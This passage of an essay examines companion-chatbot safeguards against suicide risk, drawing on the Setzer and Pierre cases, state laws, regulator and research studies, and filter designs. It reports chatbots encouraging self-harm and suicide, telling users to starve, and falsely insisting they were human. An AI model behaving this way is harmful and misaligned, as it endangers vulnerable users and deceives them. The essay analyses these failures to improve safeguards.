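Two American states now require some of these safeguards. New York's companion-chatbot law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and to remind all users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. California's, in force since January 2026, requires the same referral and, for users the operator knows to be minors, a similar reminder every three hours. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out that current laws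 don't specify what a bot should do if the user refuses the referral.

### What a word filter would have caught

In September 2023, Setzer wrote to the therapist bot that he might kill himself. That message would almost certainly have set off Character.AI's pop-up. The pop-up might not have added much, because the bot had already suggested a hotline and he had replied that it didn't understand.

The pop-up would have added more to the winter conversation with Daenerys. Setzer wrote about killing himself there too, and no published message from that character mentions a helpline. But a pop-up leaves the chat open behind it, so he could have closed it and gone back to the role-play. In the actual conversation, he and the bot returned to the role-play within minutes.

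Only the user sees a pop-up, and Setzer's parents and therapist never learned of the September message. Alerting a parent or a trained person would therefore have had a better chance of saving Setzer, who felt misunderstood, than showing him a phone number. None of the changes listed above includes such an alert.

A filter that looks for words about suicide or self-harm would not have caught "Come home" or "What if I told you I could come home right now?" It might have caught the message that the companies have kept secret, if Setzer wrote openly about dying in it. Based on the published lines alone, the pop-up would have appeared in conversations where the bot was already arguing against suicide, but not in the one where it asked him to hurry.

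A filter that checked only Pierre's messages might have found nothing in the thirteen messages of his closing exchange with Eliza, because his answers are short and the explicit words are in Eliza's questions. He must have written something more explicit just before that exchange, though.

Checking the bot's messages would have worked much better here. Software could have blocked Eliza's question about why he hadn't died sooner, then had the model write another reply or ended the role-play and shown a helpline. But eSafety found that Chai wasn't checking the output of all its models. The same check would not have blocked "please do my sweet king", which is harmless in almost any other conversation.

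### Time limits, disclaimers and age checks

The notice shown after an hour-long session would have appeared often for Setzer, who was losing sleep because of late nights on the app. It probably wouldn't have stopped him. ABA Journal reports that he deceived his parents to get around their screen-time limits, and a notice is easier to get around than those limits. According to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024), the company said only that teenagers would "eventually" be unable to dismiss the notice with a click. It would have been of no use on the last evening, when he had just recovered his phone and exchanged a few messages.

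Disclaimers were on the screen throughout Sewell Setzer's ten months on Character.AI, but the bots could contradict them, and still did after the company made them more prominent. ParentsTogether Action (2025), a group that tested the app with accounts posing as children, logged 173 instances of what it calls emotional manipulation and addiction. Some bots insisted they were human and invented evidence for it.

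The separate model for teenagers might have helped Setzer more than any of these, although the company didn't design it mainly to prevent suicide. "Home" mattered to him because a lover was waiting there. A bot that declined to be his lover would have given him less reason to go, and he might also have found it less absorbing. To help, the bot would have had to decline consistently for ten months, and Setzer would have had to register with his real age, since the company relied on what users told it.

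An enforced ban on open-ended chat for minors would have blocked Setzer regardless of what the bots wrote, because he was 14 the whole time he used the app. Character.AI says the ban goes "much further than the law requires", in a statement quoted by WKMS's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). But the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that children can still get in by entering a false birthdate. Setzer had already made a second account and tried to get in through his mother's devices, so he would very likely have tried a false birthdate too.

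None of the measures for minors would have applied to Pierre. If he had used Character.AI, he would have had the adult version with a helpline pop-up.

### How current companion bots handle a crisis

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study by Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI, provides the best recent evidence on what such bots do. It collected 960 simulated conversations through the apps' public interfaces. In each, a language model played one of six people, including a teenage boy and an elderly widow, for 20 turns. The person had suicidal thoughts but no plan in half of the conversations and was planning to act in the rest.

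Another model, GPT-5.4, then checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as glorifying suicide or replacing professional care, and seven protective ones, such as referring the person to help. The table gives the share of conversations in which GPT-5.4 counted at least five instances of harmful behaviour.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
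| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Liao and colleagues did not test Chai. The two companion apps they tested referred people to crisis help far less than the general chatbots did, at 5.4% against 82.9% on the study's measure. Once the person was planning suicide, 70.8% of conversations with the companion apps contained at least one reply that glorified suicide, moved the person closer to acting or gave harmful instructions.

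These dreadful figures suggest that the pattern in Setzer's chats, where Daenerys protested when he was explicit, no longer holds, if it was ever general. Character.AI's 2026 bots seem to get worse as people become more explicit, with the "Best Friend" character's average rising from 10.6 harmful instances to 21.2 between the two stages. A bot can also protest in one reply and offer encouragement ten replies later, which wouldn't show in the short published extracts of Setzer's chats.

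There are reasons to discount the figures somewhat. The therapist character's score is probably inflated, because "substituting professional care" is one of the harmful behaviours and a pretend therapist does that almost by definition. Two of the six experts who reviewed the definitions disagreed with the one for that behaviour. The experts checked only the definitions, and Liao and colleagues don't report comparing GPT-5.4's judgements of the conversations with a human's. GPT-5.4 scored the bots' replies, so a helpline pop-up that appeared around the chat may not have counted in the company's favour.

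The study found that Character.AI's bots fully recognised the danger in 61.7% to 88.3% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, depending on the character, but in only 16.7% to 28.3% of those about a plan. Part of this drop may come from the scoring rules. A bot loses the top mark if it misses a single message about a plan or an attempt, and such messages come mostly in the conversations about a plan. The increase in harmful replies doesn't depend on that rule, although the judge may find harm easier to spot when the talk is more explicit.

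The simulated teenagers presumably used adult accounts, since Character.AI had already closed open-ended chat to minors. Their results are therefore a fair guide to what a child who gets past the age check would encounter. At the stage of suicidal thoughts, the companion apps averaged 10.6 harmful instances in conversations with the simulated teenagers, compared with 4.2 for the general chatbots.

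Kentucky's lawsuit includes examples from real accounts, though people outside the case know little about how they arose. The attorney general filed an unredacted complaint on 7 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* describes several exchanges from 2025, after Character.AI had added the helpline pop-up. One bot encouraged a user who was considering self-harm and suggested a way to intensify it. Another insulted a user who was unhappy about their appearance and told them to starve. In March 2025 a user emailed the company's help centre to report that a bot had told them to kill themselves.

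If ordinary users received these replies without asking for them, the replies are a clearer example of steering than anything published from Setzer's chats. But somebody may have set up the bots to be cruel, edited the replies or provoked them as a test. The complaint alleges that some of the users were children, but it doesn't give everyone's age. If the state has quoted the exchanges accurately, they show that such text appeared on the app after the first round of safeguards, but not how often it appeared or whether a pop-up came with it.

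### Detecting what the user doesn't spell out

Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, take Setzer's final exchange as their opening example of harm that ordinary filters miss. Their method, GAUGE, uses the next-word probabilities that the model computes anyway. It looks up those of words from an emotion dictionary and averages them over the whole reply. It then compares the result with a pattern learned from conversations that people had labelled as safe or harmful:

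$$\text{risk} = \cos(\lambda, z)$$

Here $z$ is the list of averaged (log) probabilities for the current reply and $\lambda$ is the learned pattern. A score near 1 means that the two point in the same direction, so the reply resembles the harmful examples. In principle, this method could catch a reply that contains no alarming words, if such words were unusually likely while the model was writing it.

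GAUGE works only a little better than existing filters. Given a random harmful conversation and a random safe one, its best version ranked the harmful one as riskier about 67% of the time, compared with 59% for Llama Guard, a widely used safety filter from Meta, and 50% for guessing. On a separate set of 299 requests unsuitable for children, GAUGE let through 18 and Llama Guard 291, but this test counts only failures to block, so a filter that blocked every request, harmless or not, would have scored perfectly.

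Park and colleagues don't report a score for the "come home" exchange. It would be a hard case because the Daenerys bot was writing a happy reunion, so words of love and longing were probably more likely than words of despair. They also acknowledge the opposite problem, that a kind reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" could set off the alarm because it names a painful feeling.

Even a much better detector would struggle with a phrase that lovers in stories use all the time. Let $p$ be the share of "coming home" messages that really refer to suicide, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of innocent ones that it flags by mistake. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

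$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose one such message in 100,000 refers to suicide, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Only about one alarm in 5,600 would be genuine. A company that interrupted every flagged chat would annoy thousands of people for each one it might help, and would soon be tempted to turn the detector off.

Suppose that the detector runs only on users who have already written about killing themselves, and that one in 100 of their "coming home" messages refers to suicide. With the same accuracy, about 15% of alarms would be genuine. These numbers are invented, but they show why keeping a record of earlier messages matters more here than interpreting the latest one well. Setzer had told two bots about his suicidal thoughts. A mark on his account from September or the winter would have made his last messages look much more like references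 to suicide, without any software having to work out what "home" meant.

The mark would have to record more than the number of flagged messages, because in one study that number would have led a company to watch the wrong people. For *Beyond Her* (2026), Deng, Xie and colleagues built an imitation of Character.AI, with characters based on 500 popular ones from the real app, and had 102 adults in Australia use it for a week. Moderation software checked all 17,305 pairs of messages. It flagged 24% of the pairs from the participants with the fewest psychological problems, but 6% to 11% of those from the three more troubled groups. Most of the flags were for violence or harassment, much of it in adventure stories.

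Flags for self-harm were rare, at 70 pairs, and they didn't separate the groups well either. One arose when a participant asked a bot playing Walter White, the drug dealer from the television series *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison. The bot answered that he would choose death. The question is a reasonable one to ask about a fictional criminal, but a person could also be asking it about himself. Setzer's story of committing a crime and being executed would have been ambiguous in the same way if he hadn't just said he was thinking of killing himself.

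### Could an interruption make things worse?

Breaking character to tell Setzer that the bot was a computer program, as many people first suggest, might not have helped him. Deng and colleagues cite work arguing that repeated reminders of this kind aren't always helpful and may introduce new risks. Someone who confides in a bot because he believes nobody else understands him may hear the reminder as the loss of his only friend.

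The reminder might also have failed to address the beliefs that made dying seem reasonable to the two users. Pierre's bargain depended on Eliza being an AI, so telling him every three hours that she was not human would have confirmed its premise.

Setzer may have known that software was writing the messages and still believed that Daenerys was waiting in another world. If so, he could have taken "this is only a chatbot" to mean that the real Daenerys was somewhere else and that he would have to leave to find her. Nobody can know whether he would have, but his journal makes it a real possibility. The New York and California reminders are based on the assumption that the danger lies in mistaking the bot for a person, which doesn't fit this possibility well.

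The experimental evidence for the objection is thin. Deng and colleagues saw some participants' moods fall after a bot refused a sexual request, even when it refused in character, but this was disappointment rather than a crisis. They also report that depression scores in a mildly distressed group fell during the week of use and rose again the week after, which would support the worry about cutting people off. But the group had only ten people, and the test statistic they give for the rise ($Z = 1.05$) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, not the 0.04 they print, so the rebound may well be due to chance.

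Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, raised the same worry about the ban on under-18s. Nolan quotes her saying that Character.AI had not addressed the effect of "suddenly disabling access" on young people who had come to depend on its bots. Setzer's last five days are good reason to take this seriously. The company reduced the hours in steps over weeks, which is better than taking away a phone overnight, but that may still be too little time for someone who thinks he is losing a partner.

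None of this is a good reason to let the roleplay continue uninterrupted. An app can offer help without reminding the user that the bot isn't human, and it can do so without belittling the user's relationship with the bot. A bot can ask what the user means by "home" while staying in character. The Daenerys bot came close to this in the winter conversation, and its tone was probably part of why Setzer answered its questions.

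### After the helpline number

Nepal and colleagues tested what a bot does next by running 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 general-purpose chatbots in September 2026. In each one, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

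All 17 chatbots recommended outside help at the start, nearly always in their first reply, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending it when the user refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash recommended help again after an average of 9.94 out of ten refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01. Eight chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of the same chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

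A chatbot can keep repeating a referral without checking whether the user is safe. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in almost every reply while the user was refusing help. More worryingly, the chatbots that dropped the referral soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support. One told the user, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," which is kind but also close to what a companion bot would say.

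The researchers used no companion apps and gave the chatbots no character to play, so the percentages don't apply to Character.AI. The script does resemble Setzer's conversations, because he rejected the therapist bot's advice and the winter conversation with Daenerys drifted from suicide to sex. The therapist bot would have scored well on a safety test that stopped at the first reply. About half of the scripted conversations included a new referral after the change of subject, and the odds were ten times as high if the user had expressed an intention to act, so at least some current chatbots do return to the subject of suicide.

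Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged someone to seek help, only 173 included a question about what was stopping them. Setzer had already told the therapist bot part of what was stopping him when he said, "You really don't understand".
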